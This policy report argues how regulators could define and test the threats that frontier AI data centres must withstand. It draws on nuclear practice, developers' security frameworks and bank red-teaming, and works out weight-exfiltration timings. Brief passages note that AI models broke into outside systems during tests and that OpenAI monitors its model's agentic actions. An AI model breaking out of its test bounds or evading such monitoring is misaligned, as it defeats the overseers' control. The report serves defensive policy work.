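| Limited capabilities | A defence against listed capabilities, whoever uses them | Regular updates to the list, vetting for the most sensitive jobs, defence against military weapons | By whether the attack stayed within the list |
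| Exclusion with a government duty | A defence up to OC3, prompt reporting, and measures to limit damage | Counterintelligence, vetting, network monitoring and air defence, each from a named agency | Separately for the licensee and the responsible agency |

Full inclusion sets a clear rule. A company that builds something a foreign government would spend $1 billion to steal must protect it against that government or not build it. But the regulator would be demanding something nobody has shown to be possible. Even RAND's definition of SL5 is far weaker than the NRC's "high assurance". The regulator would have to refuse every licence or accept assurances it didn't believe. If it treated every successful theft as a violation, companies would also have a reason to search less carefully for thefts.

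The licensee would still depend on the government. Thiergart and colleagues note that the best encryption devices and a program for making trusted chips are available only to the government and its contractors. Full inclusion can't work for a cruise missile, because the licensee can't lawfully mount the defense the rule would require.

The second design borrows from the NRC's 2007 decision to define attackers by their abilities instead of their identity. The regulator would list certain methods that states use, and the licensee would have to defeat them even if a criminal gang used them. An illustrative list might include:

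- a previously unknown flaw in any one product
- one recruited employee in any job, including the most trusted
- one supplier that has tampered with its goods
- interception of radio signals from outside the fence
- two years of patient preparation

It might exclude military weapons, new ways of breaking approved encryption, and several recruited employees in the most trusted jobs.

Such a list counts what an attacker has compromised instead of measuring skill, which is hard to specify. It also suits defences built in independent layers. If a state operation has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer, it has a 9 percent chance of getting through two and a less than 1 percent chance of getting through four. But if one administrator could switch off all four, the extra layers would add little protection against that administrator. The rule would expose this weakness because, under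 it, any single employee may be working for the attacker.

The regulator couldn't copy the NRC's practice of screening out military capabilities, because that would exclude much of what an AI site needs to plan for. The regulator could instead ask whether a company can lawfully and practically counter each attack method, which would keep the useful part of the NRC's limit on what a private security force must defend against.

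Suppose a spy service spends a year stealing weights with help from one employee. Under the second design, investigators would need to work out how the thieves got in, but they wouldn't need to prove which country was responsible. A capable service will try to erase the evidence, so the regulator could require operators to keep a protected copy of their logs off site. It could also presume that an attack was within the list unless the logs showed otherwise, although that would sometimes punish a company because an intruder had covered its tracks well.

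The same design would hold a licensee responsible if one tampered cooling controller could stop the whole site, but not if a state had secretly altered the products of several independent suppliers. This seems fair, because an operator can buy from two suppliers but can't inspect every Asian factory that makes its equipment.

The third design is closest to current nuclear practice, except that it would put the government's share of the responsibility in writing. An AI licence could name the agency responsible for each excluded threat and specify what that agency must provide. After a missile strike, one inquiry would examine whether the operator had a backup, and another would examine whether the air defence matched what the government had promised.

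It would be hard to make the government keep its promise. A regulator can suspend a company's licence but has no similar penalty for the air force. Congress could require public reports on each agency's performance or offer compensation when an agency fails. It could also make the licence conditional on the protection, so that a site would have to stop training its most capable models if the government withdrew that protection, but this would punish the company for the government's failure.

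Present arrangements fall well short of such a duty. In October 2026, the NSA announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center and partner agencies had advised organisations on how to prepare for AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). IAPS wants the NSA to help AI companies detect threats on their networks, but on a voluntary basis. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a formal designation would open up federal services and tools, and that its advocates want the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to lead the work. Yet *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. An agency can't take on a legal duty to stop foreign spies if it lacks the staff to do so.

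Excluding state-level attackers also gives the wrong result for espionage. If a state's spies stole the weights over a poorly guarded network link, the licensee could say that it wasn't responsible for stopping state attackers, and the agency could say that it had no control over the link. This gap in responsibility is much worse than the one for airliners at nuclear plants, because only the licensee can close it.

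A combination of limited inclusion and exclusion with a written government duty would probably work best. Limited inclusion suits espionage and covert sabotage, where the most useful defences are inside the site and the attacker may never be identified. Exclusion suits open military attack, provided that the operator still has to limit the damage. A serious weakness of this combination is that it would leave the strongest states some ways in, though that may slightly reassure anyone who fears that a fully sealed project would invite a strike.

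Fully including state-level attackers could still guide how new sites are built, as the SL5 Task Force's six-month activation target suggests. A regulator could require operators to build new sites ready for SL5 but run them at that level only when a particular model justifies the cost. Vetting would also have to start early, because a company can't recruit and check enough trusted custodians in six months.

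## Who would write the threat statement

For now, AI developers write their own threat statements. Each company decides which attackers its security should stop and can change that decision without asking a regulator.

### The attackers that developers choose

Anthropic has published the clearest list of attackers. Its ASL-3 Security Standard protects models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the standard covered hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers who attack many targets with well-known techniques. It did not cover states that single out Anthropic, or the few other groups with similar resources. The attackers it covered correspond roughly to RAND's OC3 and below.

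That version, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also removed some insiders from the threats it covered. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog, which is reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The first was that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from a theft. The second was that few employees could steal the weights.

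This reasoning has a gap, because a single insider who published stolen weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The timing was also awkward, since Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before activating it on 22 May. Anthropic attributes the change to a deeper understanding of the threats and of its models, which may well be true. But GAO was troubled in 2006 that a nuclear threat description had shrunk after the industry objected to the cost, and Anthropic both writes its own threat description and pays for the defences.

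Anthropic's current policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has no fixed list of attackers. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, whose security measures Anthropic described in 2025 as protecting weights against non-state attackers. For more capable models, it separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| What the model can do | Attackers the industry should withstand | What Anthropic itself plans |
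|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones | Well-funded teams, with security at roughly SL4 | Similar protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Anyone, including groups backed by the strongest states, again at roughly SL4; insiders up to the chief executive | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work |

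The last row fits poorly with RAND's definitions, under which stopping the strongest states' top-priority operations takes SL5.

Anthropic says of the recommendations in the middle column that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's main reason, which is that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. The recommendations also depend on diplomacy. A developer would defend against the strongest plausible attackers that have not joined a credible safety regime, so it would no longer have to defend against a state that joined. That is a trusting assumption, since states often spy on their treaty partners.

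OpenAI bases its safeguards on what a model can do rather than on who might attack it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. After OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked the company to discuss which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI also guards against the AI model itself, which most lists of attackers leave out. It monitors its Astra model for risky actions whenever the model acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

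Google DeepMind has taken a third approach, tying the security recommendations in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's security levels. Each level has a matching class of attacker, so the framework identifies the attackers indirectly. Using RAND's levels also makes the company's choice easier to compare with those of other companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the framework with 11 others.

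These documents commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's actual security could be better or worse.

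### The EU's Security Goal

The European Union has made naming the attacker a formal step. Its AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and they can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). A company that signs the code must define a "Security Goal". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarises Measure 6.1 as requiring this goal to name the attackers that the company's security is meant to stop. Measure 6.2 requires security that meets the goal, including protection of unreleased weights and protection against insiders.

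The code requires the goal to cover at least outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also account for what the company's models can do now and may be able to do later. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so companies don't have to spend money guarding a model whose theft would change little.

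Like a DBT, the Security Goal specifies the attacker first, and the defences follow from that. The main difference is that each company writes its own goal. Two companies with equally dangerous models could name different attackers, and a company could leave out foreign intelligence services by claiming not to expect attacks from them. The EU's AI Office, which assesses compliance, could challenge such a claim and would have a strong case against a leading developer, but it would have to challenge each company separately.

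California relies even more on companies' own promises. Its law requires large developers to publish frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The law may therefore reward modest promises, because a developer that promises to stop only amateurs is less likely to break its promise and be fined than one that promises to stop spies.

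### What an author needs

Someone other than the developer could write the threat statement, but they would need legal authority over the sites, access to intelligence, technical skill, independence from whoever pays for the defences, and the power to revise it. Several of the seven American security regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied for RAND show what happens when one of these is missing.

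The electricity industry had a voluntary body, now called NERC, that set reliability and security standards for years. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress made them enforceable. The Department of Homeland Security had legal authority over high-risk chemical plants, but it went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for them, and some plants found the standards no longer relevant. That authority expired in 2023. The government's approval program for cloud services had authority but too little capacity, so some agencies got tired of waiting and used unapproved services.

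Intelligence is harder to judge from outside. One person in the industry told the researchers that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much security to buy. A threat statement is that kind of assessment, so its author would need to know what foreign intelligence services can do, not just which internet addresses they have used recently.

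Measured against these needs, the candidates look roughly like this:

| Candidate | Authority over private AI sites | Intelligence | Technical skill | Independence from the companies | Ability to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | None | Mostly second-hand | Strong | Fair | Slow by design |
| NSA | Very limited | Strongest | Strong on hacking | Good | Fast |
| Energy Department | Mainly its own sites | Strong | Strong | Good | Experienced |
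| Homeland Security | None specific to AI | Fair | Strong on ordinary cybersecurity | Good | Poor record with chemical plants |
| New agency | Whatever Congress grants | Would need access | Would have to hire | Depends on its design | Depends on the law |
| Industry body | Members' consent | Weak | Strongest on AI | Weakest | Fast |

**NIST and CAISI.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's main team for testing frontier models. IAPS says CAISI has most of the government's expertise on these models but lacks the legal authority and resources for its mission, and wants Congress to establish it in law and give it at least $84 million a year. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it could lose the access it needs for testing if they object to its threat statement. NIST's usual process of public drafts and comments is good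 for building agreement but poorly suited to secrets or emergencies, although NIST is experimenting with faster early drafts.

The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, already gives defence contractors threat intelligence and tests their networks. Mitch and colleagues think the NSA or CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, may be better suited than CAISI to intelligence work with AI companies. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. It may not want to tell dozens of companies to defend against a method it uses, so a threat statement it wrote could have gaps that only the NSA knows about.

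The Energy Department already writes a DBT, and its national laboratories have staff who understand large computers. It also owns many of the sites it protects, so it pays for the security it requires there. Even so, its DBT included weapons that the NRC's staff had dropped. The department has no authority over a data center on private land, but if a company built an AI cluster on the department's land, the department could write a threat statement into the lease.

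**Homeland Security.** CISA leads the government's dealings with the information technology industry and knows how companies respond to incidents. Homeland Security also has useful experience describing attackers, because it chairs the Interagency Security Committee, which is housed at CISA and issues a DBT for federal facilities. The chemical program is a better guide to how the department would oversee private companies, and its record isn't encouraging, partly because Congress let the program's authority lapse.

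**An industry body** could write the threat statement. Companies know their own systems best, and the SL5 Task Force's draft shows that people close to the industry can describe a very strong attacker. But that draft is voluntary, and the same people might be less demanding if it bound their employers. Groups such as the Frontier Model Forum share information about threats but can't compel anyone. One compromise is the electricity industry's arrangement, in which NERC develops the standards and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. However, GAO found in 2019 that those standards did not fully address NIST's cybersecurity guidance.

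No single agency has all the expertise and legal power needed, so dividing the work makes more sense than giving it to one of them. Intelligence officials could assess what attackers can do, CAISI could turn that assessment into technical terms, and a regulator with legal power could decide how much of the threat companies must defend against. Companies would comment on cost only at that last stage. The three agencies could disagree or wait for one another, so the regulator would need a deadline and the power to decide without the other two.

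### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues did not ask who should write a DBT, but they did ask who should set and enforce security rules for AI developers. They describe four options:

| Option | Who sets the requirements | Who has to comply | Security, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department | All developers of high-risk models | High |
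| Authorisation for federal use | The federal cloud approval program, extended to AI | Developers that want federal agencies as customers | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of AI companies and security experts | Companies that join | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nobody | Low |

The first option comes closest to a nuclear regulator. Congress would turn CAISI into the new institute and give it the power to set requirements, inspect companies and punish violations. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions. Some requirements would list specific controls, and others would set an outcome, such as keeping sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights. Such an outcome already contains a rough threat statement, and the institute would only have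 to define how sophisticated the attackers are.

The study's first option is less demanding than its "high" rating suggests. A footnote puts the outcome requirements at about RAND's SL3 and SL4. Under the second option, which RAND rates only medium, developers whose models handle secret government data would need SL5. The first option can still rate higher because it covers many more companies. But the government would demand stronger protection as a customer than as a regulator, even though a stolen model can do the same harm regardless of who bought access to it.

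The institute would sort developers by the computing used to train their models, with the strictest rules above an illustrative 10²⁶ operations. Training computation is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold ages quickly. If better algorithms keep halving the computation needed every eight months, a model with the same abilities would need only an eighth as much after two years:

10²⁶ ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10²⁵

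The newer model would fall into the middle tier, where developers need to apply only basic controls. The board would have to either keep lowering the threshold or directly test what a model can do.

Fines for the most serious violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the violation continued. The study suggests capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. A company with $20 billion in revenue would then pay at most $400 million, about what it would lose in a year by leaving a tenth of a $20 billion cluster idle for security reasons. The institute's power to halt training would probably worry such a company more.

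The ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data on how regulated sites perform to say firmly which regimes produce the best security. They interviewed 17 people, relatively few of them current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration in early 2025. Their evidence on compliance is better. When the government began auditing health care providers and defence contractors that had been vouching for their own compliance, it found widespread failures, including missing multifactor authentication. These failures are a good reason to distrust the fourth option, but they don't show that the first would keep out a spy.

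### Footholds in US law

No federal law appears to let an agency impose a threat statement on private AI data centers in general, but several laws and policies come close enough to be useful.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and Guo and Tomlinson cite it as a reason for their draft. But NIST's authority for such work comes from a law on federal information systems, and even among those, its standards cover national security systems only if the officials in charge of them agree. The plan therefore gives the government a reason to describe an attacker, but no way to require private companies to prepare for that attacker.

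The government has more influence as a buyer. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Defense Department to develop a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI it buys. The department could describe in that framework the attacker that companies must defend against, and enforce the requirement through contracts. This would bind only companies that want the department's business, and even they could train their most capable models at sites the contracts don't cover.

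President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

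In principle, the government could use the same leverage to demand better security, but such a demand would be an unreliable basis for a threat statement. Companies need to know the requirement years before they start building, and officials could drop an improvised demand as quickly as they made it. The demand would also come late, because companies usually use their best models internally before releasing them, as IAPS points out, and a thief could take the weights long before the 30 days began.

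A proper licensing law would avoid these problems, and at least one developer says it wants something similar. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results. Congress could also have that agency describe the attacker. Otherwise, each developer would still choose the threat against which the agency judged it.

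### When attackers' abilities change overnight

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat. The newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

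A threat statement written in November could have assumed that no attacker could break approved encryption. Many of an AI site's other defences depend on that assumption. One of the target sets for theft consists of the encrypted weights, their key and a way to get the weights out of the site. If the attacker can work out the key, the site can protect only the encrypted weights and the way out.

The damage may be narrower. Post-quantum standards mainly replace the methods that computers use to agree on keys and to sign software, so the weaknesses are presumably in those methods and not in the ciphers that encrypt stored files. Weights on a disk would then remain safe unless a spy had recorded the exchange that delivered their key. But a forged signature could let an intruder's code run in an enclave that accepts only signed code. No revision can protect encrypted weights that a spy service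 has already stolen, because the service can keep them until it learns how to decrypt them.

The nuclear timetable would be too slow for AI compute facilities. Plants had 18 months to comply fully with the NRC's 2003 orders. According to IAPS, estimated model performance doubles every four months, so it would double more than four times in 18 months. The two AI companies have given themselves less than seven months to change their encryption.

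Not everything in a threat statement goes out of date at the same speed, so an author could revise different parts in different ways:

- The losses to prevent would be in the public rule and would seldom change.
- The attackers' numbers, money and skills would be in an annex that the author reviews every six months.
- Technical assumptions, such as which encryption still works, could change at once by emergency order.

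After the December announcement, such an order might have required operators to assume the affected algorithms would be useless by a certain date, and to keep keys off any network that relied on them until then. Walls and chips take years to replace, so the author should avoid basing requirements for them on assumptions that could change in a week.

The drawback of emergency orders is that nobody outside the agency can object until they are in force. The NRC's 2003 orders took effect long before the public could comment. The body writing the threat statement for AI facilities could make each order expire after a year unless it had held a consultation and confirmed the order. It could also keep a public log of changes, as Anthropic does, and state whether each change made the assumed attacker stronger or weaker.

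Whoever writes the threat statement would also need a way to learn about new forms of attack. Unlike nuclear licensees, AI companies build tools that attackers can use, and they may discover a new form of attack before any intelligence agency does. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings voluntarily, but another company might hesitate if its report would trigger an expensive new requirement, so the law should oblige companies to report such discoveries promptly. IAPS has proposed that intelligence officials and CAISI agree on warning signs of dangerous AI capabilities, each linked to a planned response such as tighter export controls. A review of the threat statement could be one of those responses.

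### Who could read a classified statement

The people who most need to read a classified threat statement might not be allowed to. A company's security engineers have to know about an attacker to design against it, but many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens and would have trouble getting a clearance. So would operators of American companies' data centers abroad.

Mitch and colleagues discuss two ways to share secret intelligence with AI companies. The government could give clearances to selected employees, who would read the material in a secured room. They could discuss it in depth with officials but could tell few of their colleagues. Some companies, including Google, already handle classified data, but newer AI companies may not have the facilities. Alternatively, officials could write a tearline, a version that leaves out the sources and that more people can read.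 A tearline is easier to use, but its readers have to trust it without seeing the evidence.

A company would probably need both. A few cleared employees would read the full statement and turn it into instructions for everyone else. Some secrets wouldn't survive the translation. Suppose the statement assumes that hackers can stay hidden for 90 days and shrink the weights to 0.25 terabytes, and the company therefore limits outgoing traffic to 0.26 megabits per second. Any engineer who knows the limit and the file size can work backwards:

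0.25 terabytes × 8 ÷ 0.26 megabits per second ≈ 89 days

Classifying a figure achieves little if outsiders can deduce it from the defences. Secrecy is more useful for assumptions they can't deduce, such as which supplier's products the author believes a foreign service has altered.

Much of the rest could go in a middle category like the NRC's Safeguards Information, which is sensitive but unclassified. That category comes from nuclear law, so Congress would have to create an equivalent for AI. The government already has a broader label, Controlled Unclassified Information, for sensitive material that its contractors hold. But Defense Department auditors found in 2019 that some contractors protected such material poorly, so a label would need inspections to back it up.

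Secrecy would also prevent the public from knowing whether the assumed attacker was strong enough, as it does with nuclear plants. Anthropic's policy on its own risk reports offers a partial remedy. The company discloses where it has cut text from the public version. At least 200 employees must receive the complete text, and in some circumstances outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version and publish their opinion of the cuts. A regulator could similarly let a few cleared outsiders read the whole threat statement. They couldn't publish its figures, but they could say whether the hackers it describes are stronger or weaker than RAND's publicly defined OC3 class.

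## How an AI facility could be tested against its threat statement

A nuclear security exercise needs a described attacker, a list of targets, a separate team to play the attackers, and referees. A regulator for AI clusters could copy all of these, but not the timescale. A mock assault on a reactor takes minutes, and everyone present can see whether the attackers reached targets such as the pumps. An intrusion into a cluster may last for months, and a skilled intruder tries to leave no trace.

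A year without detected incidents at an AI site is therefore weak evidence that the site is secure. A test is more informative because the testers record everything they do, so a referee can compare their log with the defenders' and see what the defenders missed and for how long. Each test shows both whether the testers caused a loss and whether anyone noticed them.

### How regulators test banks

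The closest working model is CBEST, a testing program that British regulators have run for banks since 2014. Hired hackers attack a bank's live systems while only a few of its staff know about the test. The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, gives an average length of nine to 12 months for an assessment, including about 14 weeks for planning and carrying out the attack.

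The regulator first chooses the services whose failure could hurt customers or the financial system, and the bank proposes which systems to test. An accredited intelligence company then writes scenarios describing who might plausibly attack the bank and how. A separate team of testers turns those scenarios into a plan. Each scenario has "flags", the systems or data the testers must try to reach. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so they can test the next layer of defence in the time available.

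The European Union has similar rules under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), one of the act's articles, requires institutions to hold a test at least every three years if regulators select them, though a regulator can change the interval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires the testers to carry out at least three scenarios and spend at least 12 weeks on the attack. One scenario may use a plausible future threat that current intelligence doesn't support. That option would suit AI facilities, where new kinds of attack appear quickly.

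In these tests, unlike in a DBT, the intelligence company describes the attackers afresh for each bank, so two banks may face quite different opponents. An AI regulator could take the attacker's strength from the threat statement, which would be the same for every site, and use fresh intelligence only to choose the attacker's methods.

Neither system gives the bank a grade. The Bank of England says CBEST is "not a pass/fail test". The testers report how far they got and what they could have done with more time, and they assess how well the bank detected and responded to them. Under the EU rules, the testers and defenders also replay the attack together, and the bank must identify the root cause of each weakness. The regulator then issues an attestation as evidence that the bank held a proper test. A bank can get one even if the testers captured every flag.

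The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is only one step in an attack, so these counts don't give a failure rate. The testers most often played highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic. Some firms had unpatched systems or weak passwords, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and help desks didn't properly check who was calling. Some firms also struggled to detect data leaving their networks, which would be especially serious at a site that holds model weights.

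Such faults are discouraging after 11 years of testing, but testers deliberately look for faults, and some of the 13 firms may not have taken part before.

### US government red teams

A red team is a group that plays the attacker. Mitch and colleagues list three kinds of government team that could help test AI companies:

| Team | Whom it tests | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Government networks, including those of the Defense and Energy Departments; it can also assess defence contractors | Simulated attacks by advanced adversaries |
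| CISA | Public and private organisations | Free tests of an organisation's people, procedures and technology |
| Military cyber red teams | Military missions and systems | Testers certified by the NSA and accredited by US Cyber Command |

Some of these teams use classified intelligence to imitate particular states, which commercial testers generally can't do. The teams also run longer campaigns. CISA spent about eight months testing one federal agency in 2023, whereas commercial tests typically last two to three months.

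According to CISA (2024), the team imitated a state's hackers for about five months without first warning the agency's defenders, then spent three months working with them on improvements. It took full control of the agency's main network, reached its most sensitive servers and got into a partner organisation. After meeting its initial objectives, the team imitated less skilled attackers to attract attention, but the defenders still didn't notice it during those five months.

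A bug in the team's software once sent 8 gigabytes of traffic through the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it as unusual. At that rate, a thief could send out a compressed 0.25-terabyte copy of a model in about 31 afternoons. This was only one agency, and not an AI company, but it shows that an absence of alarms can be weak evidence that nothing is being stolen.

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) describes another test, which a critical infrastructure organisation requested. CISA's team compromised a dashboard for operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes. Similar equipment controls the power and cooling at an AI site, so the test is relevant to sabotage.

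These teams give the organisation a list of findings and recommended repairs, most urgent first, but no pass or fail grade. CISA can test federal agencies without their permission, but AI companies have to agree to a test. Mitch and colleagues expect some companies to hesitate because a government team might see trade secrets or find faults that lead to more regulation. They suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers and defenders work together openly. This would be a good way to build trust, but it can't show whether the defenders would notice an attack they hadn't been told about.

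As of 2025, the teams also had trouble recruiting and keeping staff, the military needed much of their time, and CISA's red team had shrunk after government cuts. A regulator couldn't count on them to test every AI site without a larger budget.

### A test program for one cluster

The program below is an illustration with invented figures, and no regulator has adopted it. It would test a site against the illustrative threat statement, in which remote hackers are at OC3.

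| Test | Attackers | How often | The site passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical entry | Up to five testers, who make one secret, unarmed attempt and one announced mock assault | Every year | No tester reaches a complete target set or leaves with a protected drive |
| Insider | One tester with the real access of a chosen job, for 30 days | Twice a year, with a different job each time | The tester causes no loss, and the site notices the misuse within seven days |
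| Remote campaign | Ten testers with AI tools, for six months | Every year | The testers cause no loss, and the defenders find any intrusion within 90 days |
| Dummy file | Software that tries to send the file out; the testers in the other three tests also try to take it | Every week, and during the other tests | No usable copy leaves the site |

The physical test has two parts, a secret attempt to get in and an announced assault, because armed guards might shoot an intruder they weren't expecting. In the secret attempt, testers would rely on stealth and deception and would carry proof that they were authorised. Guards and testers could then fight the announced assault with laser gear, as they do at nuclear plants.

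The insider test should use a real staff account and an ordinary work computer, because an account created for the test might look odd to the security team. The Bank of England recommends considering real user profiles and live devices for the same reason. Over several years, the regulator could repeat the test for each of the most sensitive jobs.

The remote campaign lasts six months because a 12-week test would be too short. With outgoing traffic limited to 0.26 megabits per second, stealing the compressed weights takes 89 days, so even testers who got in on the first day would be five days short of finishing after 12 weeks. The campaign would also test whether the defenders can find intruders within 90 days, which is the assumption behind the speed limit.

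A dummy weight file lets testers commit a theft without touching a valuable model. The best choice is probably an openly published model under a false name. The site's chips could run it like any other model, and nobody would lose anything if it got out. The site would have to store and encrypt it exactly like the real weights and tell only a few managers that it was a decoy. If the full file were 2 terabytes, the referee should count the removal of 0.25 terabytes as a theft, because a real thief could shrink the weights to that size. An encrypted copy would count only if the testers also got the key.

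RAND's security measures include software that tries to remove weights and a test team that tries to do so manually, but Mitch and colleagues found no detailed standard for either. Automated attempts can provide the large number of trials that mock battles can't. If the facility passed 59 weekly tests in a row, the operator could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was no higher than 5 percent. However, this result would cover only the methods programmed into the software, and a skilled thief would look for others.

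The other three losses need harmless substitutes too. For sabotage, testers could show they had reached the cooling controls but leave the settings unchanged. For tampering, they could alter a marked record in a copy of the training data that no real model will use. For seizure of computing capacity, they could run a harmless program on slightly more than 1 percent of the chips and see whether anyone stopped it within an hour.

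The regulator could also have an AI model try to take the dummy file. Because AI models have broken into outside systems during earlier tests, staff should physically disconnect the test area from the internet instead of relying on software settings.

### Who plays the attacker

The regulator should choose the testers, and all operators should pay for them through a common fee. Commercial teams could handle the physical and insider tests. A government team should lead at least some of the remote campaigns because it can use classified intelligence. The regulator would have to approve the targets and judge the results itself, so that neither the operator nor the testers could choose an easy scenario.

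Banks generally choose and pay their own testers, so regulators have set rules to limit the conflict of interest. Under the EU rules, the regulator can reject unqualified testers, and the intelligence company must always be independent of the bank. A bank may use its own staff as testers if the regulator agrees, but must bring in outsiders for at least every third test. In Britain, testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has warned its security staff, left weak systems out of the test or pressed for a favourable report. Banks must also report testers who manipulate the results. These duties help, but a testing company that wants to be hired again may be reluctant to report its customer.

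People who help write the standards for testing may also work for companies that sell the tests. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that provides red-teaming to AI developers. The paper discloses this prominently, and its independent reviewers had instructions to look for bias. The recommendation may well be right, but a regulator should get advice from people who don't stand to profit. The regulator could also bar a testing company from selling defences to any site it has tested in the past two years.

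Testers will probably use AI models, since real attackers do. If they used a model from the company they were testing, the company's staff might be able to read the attack plan in the usage logs. The testers should therefore use another developer's model or run one on their own computers.

### Starting the attacker inside

In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The insider test is one example, and a leg-up in a bank test has much the same effect. Starting with this access saves time and, more importantly, can expose interior weaknesses that a good outer defence could hide.

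Suppose a test team gets into a site in one campaign out of five, but can always steal the weights once it is inside. Four campaigns out of five would end without a theft, and the operator might conclude that the site was secure. A test that started inside would expose the weak internal defenses the first time. A state that could try 20 times, with the same chance each time, would almost certainly get in at least once.

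Assumed-breach tests are also the most practical way to include some state capabilities, because no test team can match a top intelligence service. The Pentagon's testing office reported in fiscal 2018, after more than 50 assessments, that the department's red teams still fell short of the most advanced hackers, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reported that some systems had become harder for the teams to break into, but the office didn't think defences were improving faster than foreign attackers. Those findings are old, and AI tools have since changed what attackers and defenders can do.

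A regulator can test a facility against an intelligence service's attack without matching the service's capabilities, by having testers start with the access the service would have obtained. If the threat statement lists a previously unknown flaw in one product, the operator can give the testers control of a device of that type. If it lists a recruited employee, the operator can give them that employee's access. The test then measures how much damage follows from a single compromise.

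The result of a test depends heavily on the access testers start with. Testers who start with a visitor's wifi password may achieve nothing, while those who start as the chief administrator may find the job trivial. The regulator should therefore use the threat statement to set the starting points in advance, and rotate them. It would still need some full remote campaigns, because a test that starts inside can't show how hard the site is to enter.

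### What the tests would miss or damage

Defenses against hardware tampered with before delivery are much harder to test. IAPS warns that attackers could put back doors in cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. The regulator could slip a harmless altered part into a delivery and see whether the site's inspectors found it. This would test the inspectors only against changes that the testers know how to make, and a state's changes may be more subtle. The regulator could also give testers control of one installed component.

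Testers may also miss attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions. IAPS says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against these attacks, and that outside researchers have trouble studying it because the designs are secret. A laboratory with access to those designs could test for them better than a team visiting a data center.

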